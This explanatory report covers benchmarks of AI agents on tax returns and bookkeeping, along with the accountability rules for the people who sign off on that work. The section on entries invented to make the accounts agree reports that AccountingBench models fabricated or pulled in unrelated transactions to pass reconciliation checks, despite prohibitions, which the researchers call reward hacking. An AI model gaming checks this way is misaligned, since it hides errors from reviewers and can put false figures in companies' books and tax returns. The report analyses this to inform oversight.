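Without web search, these models did only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had done on the 2024 returns. This may be partly because tax rules change every year. For 2025, for instance, the basic limit on the deduction for state and local taxes was $40,000, and a model that relies on memory may apply an older limit. Bock and colleagues had avoided this problem by choosing models whose training data covered the tax year. Web search raised the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 by 28 and 24 percentage points, so outdated or missing knowledge probably caused many of their errors. Even with web search, about a third of their returns were wrong.

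### What tax software does by fixed rules

Conventional tax software uses a calculation engine, a program in which people have written out the formula for each line and the connections between lines. To find total wages, for example, it adds up box 1 of every wage statement and makes a few adjustments for special cases. Because the rules are built in, the program uses the tax table every time, and the same inputs always produce the same return.

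Building such an engine is slow because the federal and state rules run to more than 75,000 pages, and the IRS provides no complete set of answers to check against. According to Bock and colleagues, only about a dozen engines have ever existed. Han and colleagues report that Direct File, the IRS's own filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build.

An engine doesn't check whether its inputs are true. If someone enters "single" for the worker with a son, it will correctly calculate the tax for that status, $3,767. A model working with an engine can leave the arithmetic to it, but still has to read the documents, find the missing facts and enter every fact in the right place. Some inputs also need judgment, such as whether a hotel stay was a business expense.

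Models can also help write the engine. Han and colleagues had them translate the tax forms into a program line by line. They compared the program's results with example returns, had the model rewrite any line that disagreed, and then tested the finished program on returns it had not seen. GPT-6 Astra's program got every test return right for both 2024 and 2025, though the model got only 66% of the 2025 returns right when it calculated them itself. Opus 5.5's programs got 92% of the 2024 returns and 85% of the 2025 returns right. A more ordinary debugging method raised the 2025 figure to 95%.

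A perfect score on these returns doesn't prove that a program is correct. The test returns exercised only about 73% of the possible branches in the tax forms, so rules for less common situations went untested. Han and colleagues also compared 50 lines of Opus 5.5's code with a reference program and found seven that could give different results. Six were the model's errors, and the seventh was an error in the reference program, which used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers where the official instructions give $200,000.

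A mistake in a program affects every return that uses the faulty line. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 miscalculated refunds, so every return with a refund was wrong and only 35% of the returns were fully correct. Running the program again would give the same wrong refunds. But once someone finds the mistake, one correction fixes every refund, which isn't possible when a model calculates each return separately.

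### Working from source documents

Agents make errors even when reading the documents. In micro1's *Realm*, a test from April 2026, agents received wage statements, investment records and a description of the taxpayer's life, and had to produce a complete return. Tax professionals wrote at least 20 checks for each case. The three models tested passed about 50% of the checks on figures copied from a document, 40% on intermediate totals, and 23% on final figures such as the tax or refund.

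Many of the errors arose before any long calculation, because half of the copied figures were already wrong or missing. No run scored above 0.89 out of 1, so none produced a fully correct return. micro1 supplies data for training AI models, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses that more data could fix. These figures don't apply to the newer models it has since tested.

### Facts the agent has to ask for

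Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from autumn 2026, tests whether an agent notices that it needs more information. It contains 55 invented taxpayers with returns for 2025. The agent receives some of the facts, IRS guidance and an empty workbook of tax forms. A simulated taxpayer has the remaining facts but answers only the question asked. In the earlier example, an agent would have to ask about the worker's household to learn about her son.

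The correct returns come from 3,142 rules covering 63 tax issues. Each rule fills in one field of a form and cites an official source. A certified public accountant checked every rule against its source and reviewed all 55 cases.

TaxLab has three scores:

- **Final outcome:** the share of cases in which the main form ends with the correct result.
- **Key fields:** the share of fields chosen by the accountant that are correct.
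- **Perfect filing:** the share of cases in which all the key fields are correct.

Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score for perfect filing, at 64.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 was best on the other two measures, with 91.9% of key fields and 81.8% of final outcomes correct.

No model scored higher than 64.0% for perfect filing, so in at least 17.8% of cases Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome but got a key field wrong. Such an error can be harmless, as when an agent miscalculates a medical deduction for a taxpayer who is better off with the standard deduction. But if the agent records the wrong investment loss to carry forward, next year's tax may be wrong even if this year's is right.

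The published scores don't show how often agents failed because they didn't ask. An agent that never asks about the worker's household gets the same result as one that asks and then chooses the wrong filing status, and an agent that guesses correctly gets full marks. The agents' listed tools also didn't include a separate tax engine, so ordinary software might have prevented some of their errors.

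The finished return doesn't show whether the agent skipped a question, so a second model that sees only the return could miss the omission, just as the reviewers missed passages deleted from scientific papers.

### Errors tend to occur together

With 91.9% of fields correct and independent errors, the chance of a perfect return would be 0.919^n for a return with n key fields.

| Key fields in a return | Perfect returns if errors were independent |
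|---|---|
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 40 | 3% |

Opus 5.5 got 64.0% of returns perfect, although its accuracy on key fields can't have been higher than Fable 5.1's 91.9%. If its errors were independent, it could have reached 64.0% only if returns had at most about five key fields. Columbia DAPLab's summary doesn't give the number of key fields, but a return that combines several tax issues very likely has more than five, which would mean that errors tend to occur together in the same returns.

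At least 8.1% of Opus 5.5's key fields were wrong, and all of those errors were in the 36% of returns that weren't perfect. If the returns have similar numbers of key fields, at least 22% of the key fields in those imperfect returns were wrong. If errors were independent, with the same 8.1% error rate and 20 fields per return, that share would be about 10%.

Han and colleagues' results have the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra with web search got 88.6% of lines right. If errors were independent, only 30% of ten-line returns would be fully correct, but 66% were.

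One mistake on a return can cause others, as in the worked return, where a single wrong filing status made five amounts wrong. Some returns are also harder than others, so errors tend to cluster in them. For both reasons, the share of correct fields is a poor guide to how many returns are ready to file.

Errors also cluster on particular tax issues. Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average, so a firm could send every return with that deduction to an accountant. This would work less well with weaker models, because TaxLab found that their errors were spread over more issues. Access to official guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's perfect-filing score by 7.3 percentage points, or about four cases in 55.

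### Partial marks and complete answers

Corporate tax departments also research questions such as which rule applies to a merger or which forms a company must file. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests agents on 193 private questions of this kind. Tax experts wrote an average of about 24 checks for each answer and marked roughly 40% of them as essential. GPT-5.4 grades the answers.

An answer earns points for each check it passes, but a single failed essential check reduces its score to zero. Citations also count:

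score = share of points earned × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of citations that lead to a real, authoritative source).

A stricter measure, All-Pass, counts only answers that pass every check. Claude Fable 5.1 led on both measures, with 77.6% for partial credit and 49.2% for All-Pass. Claude Opus 5 came second, with 75.1% and 45.6%.

Suppose an answer has good citations and passes every check except a minor one worth 1 point out of 40. It scores 97.5% with partial credit and zero under All-Pass. Even a model with a 97% chance of passing each of 24 checks, independently of the others, would give a complete answer only 48% of the time.

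An answer that leaves out an essential point or gets it wrong scores zero on both measures, so the entire 28-point gap comes from answers that got every essential point right but missed something less important. No answer can score above 100%, so at least 77.6% of Fable 5.1's answers must have got every essential point right.

The right measure therefore depends on who reads the answer. An accountant who knows the field may easily add a missing citation, so the partial score is fairer for that reader. If no such accountant checks the answer before the company acts on it, the All-Pass score is safer, though a missing citation lowers it as much as a missed filing deadline does.

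One public question shows how much scores can depend on the choice of checks. The question was how New York and California treat a tax credit that a partnership passes on to its partners, and whether each state refunds any excess. Fable 5.1 scored 91%, missing two minor points, one of them a citation. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and eleven of those failed the same essential check, on how New York treats a partner who gets credits from more than one partnership. The question didn't mention such a partner, so some of these answers may have been incomplete without being wrong. Since so many models left out the same point, asking a second model would often not have helped.

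The checks test whether an answer includes the required points, so a long answer may contain a false statement without losing credit. Fable 5.1's answers averaged 2,366 words, about four times the length of the experts' reference answers, so an accountant has much more to verify.

Calculation was the easiest of the six categories for nearly every model, with a top partial-credit score of 88%. The top scores were lowest for preparing forms and filings (73%) and for disputes and precedents (71%). These agents had a calculator and could look up laws by citation, so arithmetic was less of an obstacle than finding and applying the right rule.

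### Repeated runs on tax work

Bock and colleagues ran each model four times on every return, at several settings for how much it could reason. The share of returns that a model got right in every run counted fell as they counted more of them.

In the *Realm* test, the models' working methods affected their consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 usually wrote one program to calculate the whole return. Its results were highly consistent, according to micro1, but it couldn't correct errors along the way. GPT-5.4 worked in small steps and checked its results as it went. It had the highest average score, but its results varied more from run to run.

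Rivet's *TaxBench* has more than 500 prompts, many of them from real client work. It reports both first-attempt accuracy and pass^5, the chance of success in all five runs. Rivet is an accounting firm that combines its own AI software with human accountants. It built the test to evaluate its own products, and it benefits from the conclusion that models need professional supervision.

| | First-attempt accuracy | Reported pass^5 |
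|---|---|---|
| Tax knowledge (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 84.2% | 42.3% |
| Tax calculations (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 77.2% | 27.5% |
| Finding data in client files (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 74.5% | 22.9% |

These pass^5 figures are almost exactly the first-attempt rates raised to the fifth power (for example, 0.842^5 is 42.3%). Rivet therefore appears to have calculated them from overall accuracy instead of counting how often the agent answered each question correctly all five times. This method gives too low a figure when some questions are easier than others, as it did for agent A. The true pass^5 for tax knowledge could be between about 42% and 84%.

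Rivet's own example suggests that some of the errors do repeat. A client in New York was planning to leave the state before selling shares because three AI chatbots had told him that New York doesn't follow a federal tax exemption for such sales. According to Rivet, New York does follow it, but the chatbots' agreement made the wrong answer more convincing.

In another of Rivet's questions, a parent with an income of $28,050 paid $15,000 for the care of one child. At that income, the tax credit is 28% of up to $3,000 in care expenses, so the right answer is $840. Many models apply the $3,000 limit but use 20%, the rate for higher incomes, and answer $600. Running the same model again may well repeat this mistake, while a fixed formula would prevent it.

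There is still no good published figure for how consistently current agents complete whole returns. TaxLab's 64.0% doesn't correspond to a whole number of its 55 cases (35 cases would be 63.6%), so it is probably an average over several runs. Columbia DAPLab doesn't report how many cases an agent got right on every run.

### A forecast from May 2025

In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken when an agent would be able to do his taxes from start to finish, including searching his email and deciding which purchases were business expenses.

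Douglas expected that in May 2026 an agent would be able to click through tax software but not do the taxes "with a high degree of trust". The *Realm* results from April 2026 support his prediction, since none of the three models produced a fully correct return.

Patel then asked whether an agent would do the job reliably by the end of 2026. Douglas was confident about receipts and company expense reports. He said that doing the whole job reliably depended on whether someone at an AI company cared enough to train a model to interpret the tax code. This makes the forecast hard to judge, because if agents fall short, the reason may be that the companies didn't make the effort.

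By autumn 2026, agents could complete many returns and ask for missing facts, which is progress. But even the best got a key field wrong in 36% of TaxLab's cases, and TaxLab's tidy workbook is easier to use than an inbox full of receipts. If "reliably" means that a taxpayer can file the return without checking it, these results don't meet the forecast. Douglas and Bricken also pointed out that people make mistakes on their taxes, and Bricken said he had overpaid his as a student. An agent could match an ordinary taxpayer well before anyone should file its returns unchecked, especially since a paid preparer can face penalties for errors.

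Patel also asked whether agents would be able to flag the items they were unsure about. Douglas said they would by the end of 2026, but he expected them to have difficulty doing it consistently. None of these tax tests reports a score for this ability.

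## Keeping and closing a company's books

Most of the figures in a company's tax return come from its books, the running record of what it earns, spends, owns and owes. An agent that keeps the books starts each month from its own closing balances for the previous month, so its earlier mistakes carry over.

### Double entry, reconciliation and the monthly close

Under double entry, every transaction changes at least two accounts. When a company buys a $900 laptop, its equipment rises by $900 and its cash falls by $900. Accountants record these changes as debits and credits, and total debits must equal total credits. Comparing the totals exposes an entry with a missing side, but not a payment recorded in the wrong account.

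Reconciliation means comparing the ledger (the full list of accounts and entries) with an outside record such as a bank statement. Suppose the ledger shows $42,000 in the bank and the statement shows $42,900. If the company has written a $900 check that nobody has cashed yet, that explains the difference and the account reconciles. An unexplained difference usually means an entry is missing, duplicated or wrong.

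The monthly close is the work of finishing one month's accounts. *What Is Continuous Close?*, by the accounting software company Digits, describes the usual routine at an accounting firm. Staff correct payment categories, add accruals, reconcile the accounts and deal with exceptions, and a partner signs off around the fourth or fifth day. Accruals record income or costs that belong to the month even though the money moves later, such as December's electricity when the bill arrives in January.

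A company's cash, equipment and debts carry over from one month to the next, so their closing balances become the next month's opening balances. Profit is counted from zero each month, but its effect remains in owners' equity, which is what the company owns minus what it owes.

### One misclassified payment over three months

A hypothetical company starts January with $50,000 in cash and no debts. Each month its customers pay $10,000 and it pays $6,000 in wages. On January 2 it also pays $12,000 for a year's insurance. The agent should record this payment as an asset, prepaid insurance, and move $1,000 of it into expenses each month. Instead, it records the whole $12,000 as a January expense.

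| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at month end, either way | $42,000 | $46,000 | $50,000 |
| Prepaid insurance, correct | $11,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Prepaid insurance, agent's books | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Profit, correct | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Profit, agent's books | −$8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Owners' equity, correct | $53,000 | $56,000 | $59,000 |
| Owners' equity, agent's books | $42,000 | $46,000 | $50,000 |

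A company with steady profits appears to have made a large loss and then recovered. The debits equal the credits and the cash matches the bank statement in all three months, so neither check reveals the error. February and March are wrong even though the agent makes no new mistake in them, because the opening balances contain no prepaid insurance to move into expenses.

This error shrinks by $1,000 a month and disappears when the policy ends. But the agent can repeat it if it treats January's entry as a precedent. Suppose the company pays $6,000 for a year's software license at the start of February, and the agent records that as an immediate expense too. By the end of February, the books understate assets by $15,500, up from $11,000 a month earlier. The formula for independent steps doesn't apply to such a case, because one mistake causes the others.

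### AccountingBench

In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, tested how models handle a series of closes. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, used a year of records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' balances with a certified public accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later they were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. If 15% is about half a million dollars, total balances would be roughly $3.3 million, and a 1% error could be about $33,000.

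In a Hacker News discussion, members of the Penrose team attributed the models' good start to clean opening balances in the first month and eight months of earlier transactions that the models could imitate. Later months started from the models' own balances. In one example, a bank account's opening balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. The models tended to do nothing about such discrepancies or to make a quick first pass without removing duplicates, which left more errors in the next month's balances.

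The length of the record doesn't fully explain the decline, because the team cleared each model's context every month and let it look up past decisions with its tools. But the earlier mistakes stayed in the ledger, which the models had to use.

Some mistakes were like the insurance example. Lee's *AI In Accounting*, a summary from an accounting firm, notes that the models tended to slip back into recording costs when money moved, and that some could not close the books for even one month. In another case, Claude recorded a hosting bill as a software subscription, although it was part of the direct cost of the company's product. The distinction affects gross profit, which investors in software companies watch closely.

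AccountingBench covers one company. Penrose ran each model three times and charted only the run with the best final accuracy, so the chart overstates the models' typical performance. All of the models are now out of date. Penrose singled out Claude and Grok 4 as the strongest, and their developers have since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6. The 15% figure comes from mid-2025 models, so it can't be used as an estimate for current ones.

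### Entries invented to make the accounts agree

The models kept passing the reconciliation checks while their books got worse. According to Penrose, this happened because some models invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones until the numbers matched. One model wrote that the sign errors were getting too complex and that it would look for an old transaction to make up the difference.

The instructions explicitly prohibited this. According to the team, the warnings made it less common at first, but the models eventually ignored them. Claude and Grok kept trying until something passed. The team considers these errors closer to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify, than to ordinary invented facts.

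Such a repair is worse than an open discrepancy. Suppose an agent records a customer's $700 payment twice, so the ledger shows $700 more in the bank than the statement does. The agent can report the difference, or it can invent a $700 purchase of office supplies to make the balances match.

| | Difference reported | Purchase invented |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in the ledger | $700 too high | Correct |
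| Amount the customer owes | $700 too low | $700 too low |
| Expenses | Correct | $700 too high |
| Profit | Correct | $700 too low |
| Bank reconciliation | Fails | Passes |

The invented purchase leaves the original mistake in place, adds a new one and removes the difference that showed something was wrong. While that difference remained, a reviewer knew the account, month and amount to search for, and could probably have found the duplicate in minutes. Once the account reconciles, nobody has a reason to look. The company may never collect the $700 its customer owes, and its tax return may claim a purchase that never happened.

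Commenters in the same thread point out that human bookkeepers also often add an entry to force the accounts to agree, which accountants call a plug. If the plug is honestly labeled, the next reader can at least see that something is unresolved, whereas an invented purchase looks like any other.

An agent that can move on only when the numbers match gains nothing by reporting that they don't, just as a model gains nothing by answering "I don't know" on a benchmark that gives no credit for it. A company can reduce the incentive to hide a mismatch by letting the agent finish with an unexplained difference, as long as the agent lists it. The company can also have its software reject any entry that doesn't refer to a bank transaction or a source document. That would stop an agent from inventing a purchase, but the agent could still attach a real transaction or document that is unrelated to the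 entry.

### Newer tests of whole jobs

Agents also have difficulty when they start from someone else's books. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, gave nine models 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month. The test, APEX-Accounting, comes from Mercor, which sells AI training data, and Ramp, which sells software for accountants. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote the tasks and an average of 13.7 grading criteria for each.

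At the launch in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Far fewer answers were completely correct. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the best pass@8, solving 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best pass^8, solving 2.6% of the tasks, or about four, in all eight runs. For 58% of the tasks, no model produced a correct answer in any run.

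Grading errors could account for part of the low pass^8. An AI judge graded the answers and agreed with experts on 97% of criteria. If it wrongly failed 3% of correct items at random, a perfect answer to a task with 14 criteria would get full marks only 65% of the time, and eight perfect answers would all get full marks only about 3% of the time. The judge's actual errors may be rarer on correct answers, or may recur on the same criteria, so the size of the effect is unknown. Grading errors are a less likely explanation for the 58% of tasks that no model solved, because the nine models made 72 attempts in total at each.

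Kern and colleagues also examined 74 failures by the three leading models and attributed 53 to faulty reasoning. For example, an agent might notice a discrepancy early on but leave it out of the final entry. Surrounding the model with more specialized software, which imitated parts of Ramp's accounting agent, raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points, though this version lacked many features of the full product.

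The top score has since risen from 56.4% to 71.5% as of November 2026, according to the benchmark's current page, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. The test now has 100 tasks instead of 160, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable. Mercor still concludes that agents can't reliably close the books, because the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

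Real company files are messier than fictional ones. *Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests finance and accounting work using spreadsheets and emails from the energy company Enron and from financial institutions. Its 172 workflows contain 384 tasks and 1,710 spreadsheets, with 27 million cells in all. According to Paper Notes' summary of the study, GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of the workflows and spent an average of 16.8 minutes on each.

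Finch's workflows have only about 2.2 tasks on average. If failures were independent, GPT 5.1 Pro would have had to fail about one task in three to score so low, so a long chain of rare errors doesn't explain the result. But GPT 5.1 Pro is no longer a leading model. Many of the workflows also concern budgeting, trading or asset management, so Finch is better evidence about untidy spreadsheets than about the monthly close.

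### DualEntry's test of separate tasks

DualEntry, another seller of accounting software, tests models on 101 questions in eight areas. ERP News' *AI Still Falls Short of End-to-End Accounting, Despite Benchmark Gains* reports the results from April 2026. Models correctly answered more than 90% of the questions on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but only about 50% of those on the month-end close. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 79.2%.

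Models seem to have trouble deciding which month a cost or payment belongs to, as in the insurance example, even when they don't have to carry a balance forward. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) describes separate questions with just enough background to answer each one. Its close questions cover accruals, deferrals, depreciation and reversals, which all require deciding on the right month. This suggests a simpler reason for the drop than the many connected steps in a close, which is the explanation ERP News gives.

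Only 12 questions covered the close, and 13 covered classification. If a model gets six of the 12 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 21% to 79%. The difference between the two areas is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The overall scores have also changed between editions. In DualEntry's spring table, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6%. In August, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (Abaza, 2026) reports 80.2% for the same model, ahead of the newer Opus 5 at 72.3%. DualEntry gives no reason for the increase, which could have come from a fault in the first test or a change in the software around the model, so comparing scores from different editions is unsafe. The August leader, Grok 4.5, scored 84.2%, one question more than the two models behind it.

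DualEntry benefits from the conclusion that models need accounting software and controls around them. Its results still deserve some weight because a fixed rule determines whether each answer is correct and because APEX-Accounting found similar weaknesses in closing the books.

### Digits' comparison with accountants

In June 2026, Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reported that five general-purpose models beat outsourced accountants at classifying 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The best model got 81% right, or 87% with extra tools and context, while Digits' own system got 97.8%.

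*Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digits measured human performance for its January edition. Twelve people, some experienced accountants and others accounting students about to graduate, were divided into groups of three. Each group classified 500 transactions from one business, with its members working alone. They were right 79.1% of the time and took about 34 seconds per transaction.

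The accountants had the same information as the models: a description of the transaction, the amount, the account it came from and the company's list of categories. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out much of what a company's own bookkeeper knows. From "Uber, $44.80" alone, nobody can tell whether an employee was visiting a client or ordering lunch. A bookkeeper could check how the company had treated similar payments or ask the employee.

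For 10.4% of the transactions, all three accountants chose different categories, so at least two of them had to be wrong. If 79.1% is the average accuracy of individual accountants, these cases account for at least a third of the human errors. Many of the mistakes may therefore reflect a lack of information more than a lack of skill.

The comparison with Digits' own system is less fair, because that system also uses a business's operating data and its earlier bookkeeping decisions. The transactions in the January edition also came from Digits' customers. The system's lead over the people and the models partly reflects how much this extra information helps.

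The best general-purpose models beat accountants only narrowly, and some new releases score below them. In a November 2026 ranking, Digits places three of the four settings of GPT-6 Luna and one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash above the accountants, and all the listed versions of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 below them. Digits also states that its own system is 23% more accurate than the best of these models. If Digits' system still scores 97.8%, the best model would score about 79.5%, only 0.4 points above the accountants' January score, or eight transactions in 2,000.

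### Better than people, but not ready

Most of the disagreement between these results comes from the size of the job that each test scores.

| Test | What counts as one success | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| DualEntry, August 2026 | A correct answer to one accounting question | 84.2% |
| Digits, June 2026 | The right category for one transaction | 81% |
| Finch | A complete spreadsheet workflow | 38.4% |
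| APEX-Accounting, July 2026 | A month-end task fully solved at least once in eight runs | 21.5% |
| APEX-Accounting, July 2026 | The same kind of task fully solved in all eight runs | 2.6% |

The tests used different models and material, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. But a model can be good at choosing categories and still fail at a close, which also requires it to find missing entries, put costs in the right month and explain differences.

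Being more accurate than accountants also doesn't make a model ready to use. In a month with 500 transactions, a model with 81% accuracy would put 95 in the wrong category, and accountants with 79.1% accuracy would misplace about 105. Someone would still have to correct the model's work before the company could rely on it. Even at 97.8% accuracy, 11 transactions would be wrong. Whether those 11 matter depends on what they are. Recording a taxi fare as a meal hardly changes the accounts, while recording a loan as revenue could make an unprofitable company look profitable.

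There is too little evidence to show that people would do better than the models on the larger jobs. AccountingBench treats an accountant's books as the correct answer, so it can't reveal that accountant's mistakes. The launch results for APEX-Accounting give no score for professionals working under the same conditions as the models. The one test here that measured people found them wrong about a fifth of the time, though they had little information to work with. An ordinary accountant might also miss at least one of the 14 criteria on many month-end tasks.

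Agents can be useful without closing the books alone. Public Accountant describes a field study by researchers at Stanford and MIT in which accountants with AI bookkeeping tools finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average. They moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to checking and to talking with clients, and the quality of the accounts did not fall.

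## Who answers for mistakes in tax and accounting

An agent can't sign a tax return or a set of accounts, so a person or a company always answers for its work. In the United States, up to four parties are responsible: the taxpayer, the paid preparer, the executives who certify a public company's accounts, and the auditor. Each may have to show where a figure came from.

### Who signs, and what they must be able to show

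| Who | What they answer for | What they must be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | A return that is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge | Records of income and expenses, and proof of eligibility for credits |
| Paid preparer | Positions with reasonable support in law, and due diligence on certain claims | The client's documents, the questions asked and the answers |
| Chief executive and finance chief of a public company | Accounts that fairly present the company's finances, and working internal controls | Links from figures to transactions, and records of checks and approvals |
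| Auditor | An opinion on whether the accounts contain a material misstatement | The evidence, the work done on it, and who did and reviewed that work |

Taxpayers sign their returns under penalties of perjury, even if someone else prepared them. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a preparer who understates a client's tax can expose the client to a higher bill and penalties. If the preparer overstates it, the client may lose money, like the worker in the earlier example whose wrong filing status cost her $975.

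Preparers also face their own penalties. A preparer who understates a client's tax by taking an unreasonable position owes $1,000 or half of the income from preparing that return, whichever is greater. The penalty is $1,000 if the preparer earned $300 from the return and $2,500 if the preparer earned $5,000. Failing to sign a return or give the client a copy costs $65 each time, up to $32,500. Willfully preparing a false return can bring a fine of up to $100,000 and up to three years in prison.

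All paid preparers have extra duties when a client claims certain benefits, such as the Earned Income Tax Credit or head-of-household status. They must ask enough questions to establish that the client qualifies, and keep a record of the answers. If a preparer's agent claims head-of-household status without asking who lives with the client, the preparer has failed this duty even if the client qualifies.

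Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, the checks that prevent or catch errors. They can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false report, though they don't guarantee that every figure is correct.

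The auditor gives reasonable but not absolute assurance about the accounts, and the executives remain responsible for them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies, requires them to keep records from which an experienced auditor with no connection to the job can tell what the team did, what evidence it found and who reviewed the work.

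### Why a correct figure can be unusable

Suppose an agent correctly reports that a self-employed designer spent $4,200 on business travel, but leaves no list of trips and receipts. Her accountant can't tell whether the agent made up the figure. The IRS can refuse the deduction because the taxpayer has to prove it. At a 22% tax rate, she would then owe another $924 in income tax.

The accountant needs to check the agent's work against evidence from outside the model, such as a receipt, a bank transaction or the text of a tax rule. If the accountant runs the agent again or asks it to describe its work, the second answer or the description may be wrong too.

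In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, says an AI-prepared entry needs enough supporting information for an accountant to judge its accuracy. The company also needs a record that someone reviewed the entry, because its auditors will want to know whether the right person approved it.

### Guidance on AI from the IRS, the PCAOB and the FRC

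On June 24, 2026, the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issued guidance on generative AI in tax practice, its first according to Peck's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* The guidance applies existing rules, Circular 230, to the new tools. *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the duties of diligence, competence and confidentiality stay the same and that qualified professionals must make the final decisions. Practitioners remain fully responsible for the accuracy of their work, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use*. The office cited recent cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers over their use of generative AI.

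But most paid preparers are not subject to Circular 230. It covers attorneys, certified public accountants (CPAs) and a few other groups with credentials, who made up about 296,000 of the 870,000 registered preparers in December 2025, by GAO's count. The IRS tried to extend testing and education requirements to the other two-thirds in 2011, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the agency lacked the authority. These preparers still face the penalties in the tax code, but they don't have the wider professional duties described in the new AI guidance, even if they use the same software as a CPA.

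The PCAOB has no comparable guidance on AI. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit* notes that older standards still largely govern auditors' use of AI, and that the board asked for public comments in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of the replies put AI among the most urgent subjects. Christina Ho, then a board member, said in November 2025 that the PCAOB was falling behind. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), she called for clear principles on validating models and documenting their use.

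A recent PCAOB rule on audit evidence matters for agents, although it isn't specific to AI. In October 2025, the PCAOB (2025) published examples of how to apply it. When a company receives electronic information from outside, such as bank data, and passes it to its auditor, the auditor has to consider whether the company could have changed it. If an agent downloads and reformats the bank data, the auditor has to examine the agent too.

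In March 2026, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) calls the first from any audit regulator. Under the guidance, audit firms should consider how a tool could fail, test it for each use, and retest it after a significant update. Human reviewers need enough expertise to spot errors and should know that the tool may sound confident when it is wrong.

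FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a tool that summarizes the minutes of board meetings. The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages and cites a passage for each statement in its summary. This directs the auditor's attention to the most relevant passages, but the auditor still reads the minutes and records in the audit file how the summary affected later work.

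The FRC accepts a higher risk of faulty output from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to find a serious misstatement. Suppose a company has 5,000 contracts, ten of which contain a lease missing from its accounts. An auditor who reads a random 100 without making a mistake has about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten. An AI tool that reads all 5,000 but misses 30% of the leases would find seven on average. The tool is less reliable on each contract but gives the auditor a much better chance of discovering the problem.

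### The Air Canada ruling

A company that puts software in front of customers can be liable for what the software tells them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned advice from the airline's website chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But according to a page linked from that answer, the airline did not accept applications after travel.

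Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of its website, and that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what he paid and what the reduced fares would have cost.

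The Air Canada ruling is narrow. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, including American ones. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, so a company that tests and monitors its software might have a better defense. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it's unclear from the case whether a language model caused the error. The tribunal also didn't decide whether a company can recover its losses from the software's supplier.

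An accounting firm would struggle to make Air Canada's argument about an agent that prepares its clients' returns. The firm chooses the agent, charges for its work and has professional duties that an airline doesn't.

### Human preparers also make mistakes

Accountability does not by itself make people accurate. In early 2014, GAO investigators posed as a waitress or a mechanic at 19 randomly chosen offices of tax preparation chains in one American metropolitan area. McTigue (2014) told the Senate in *Paid Tax Return Preparers* that only two of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund.

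| Refund compared with the correct amount | Preparers |
|---|---|
| $52 too low | 1 |
| Correct to within $1 | 2 |
| $17 to $100 too high | 5 |
| $654 too high | 4 |
| $2,677 to $3,718 too high | 7 |

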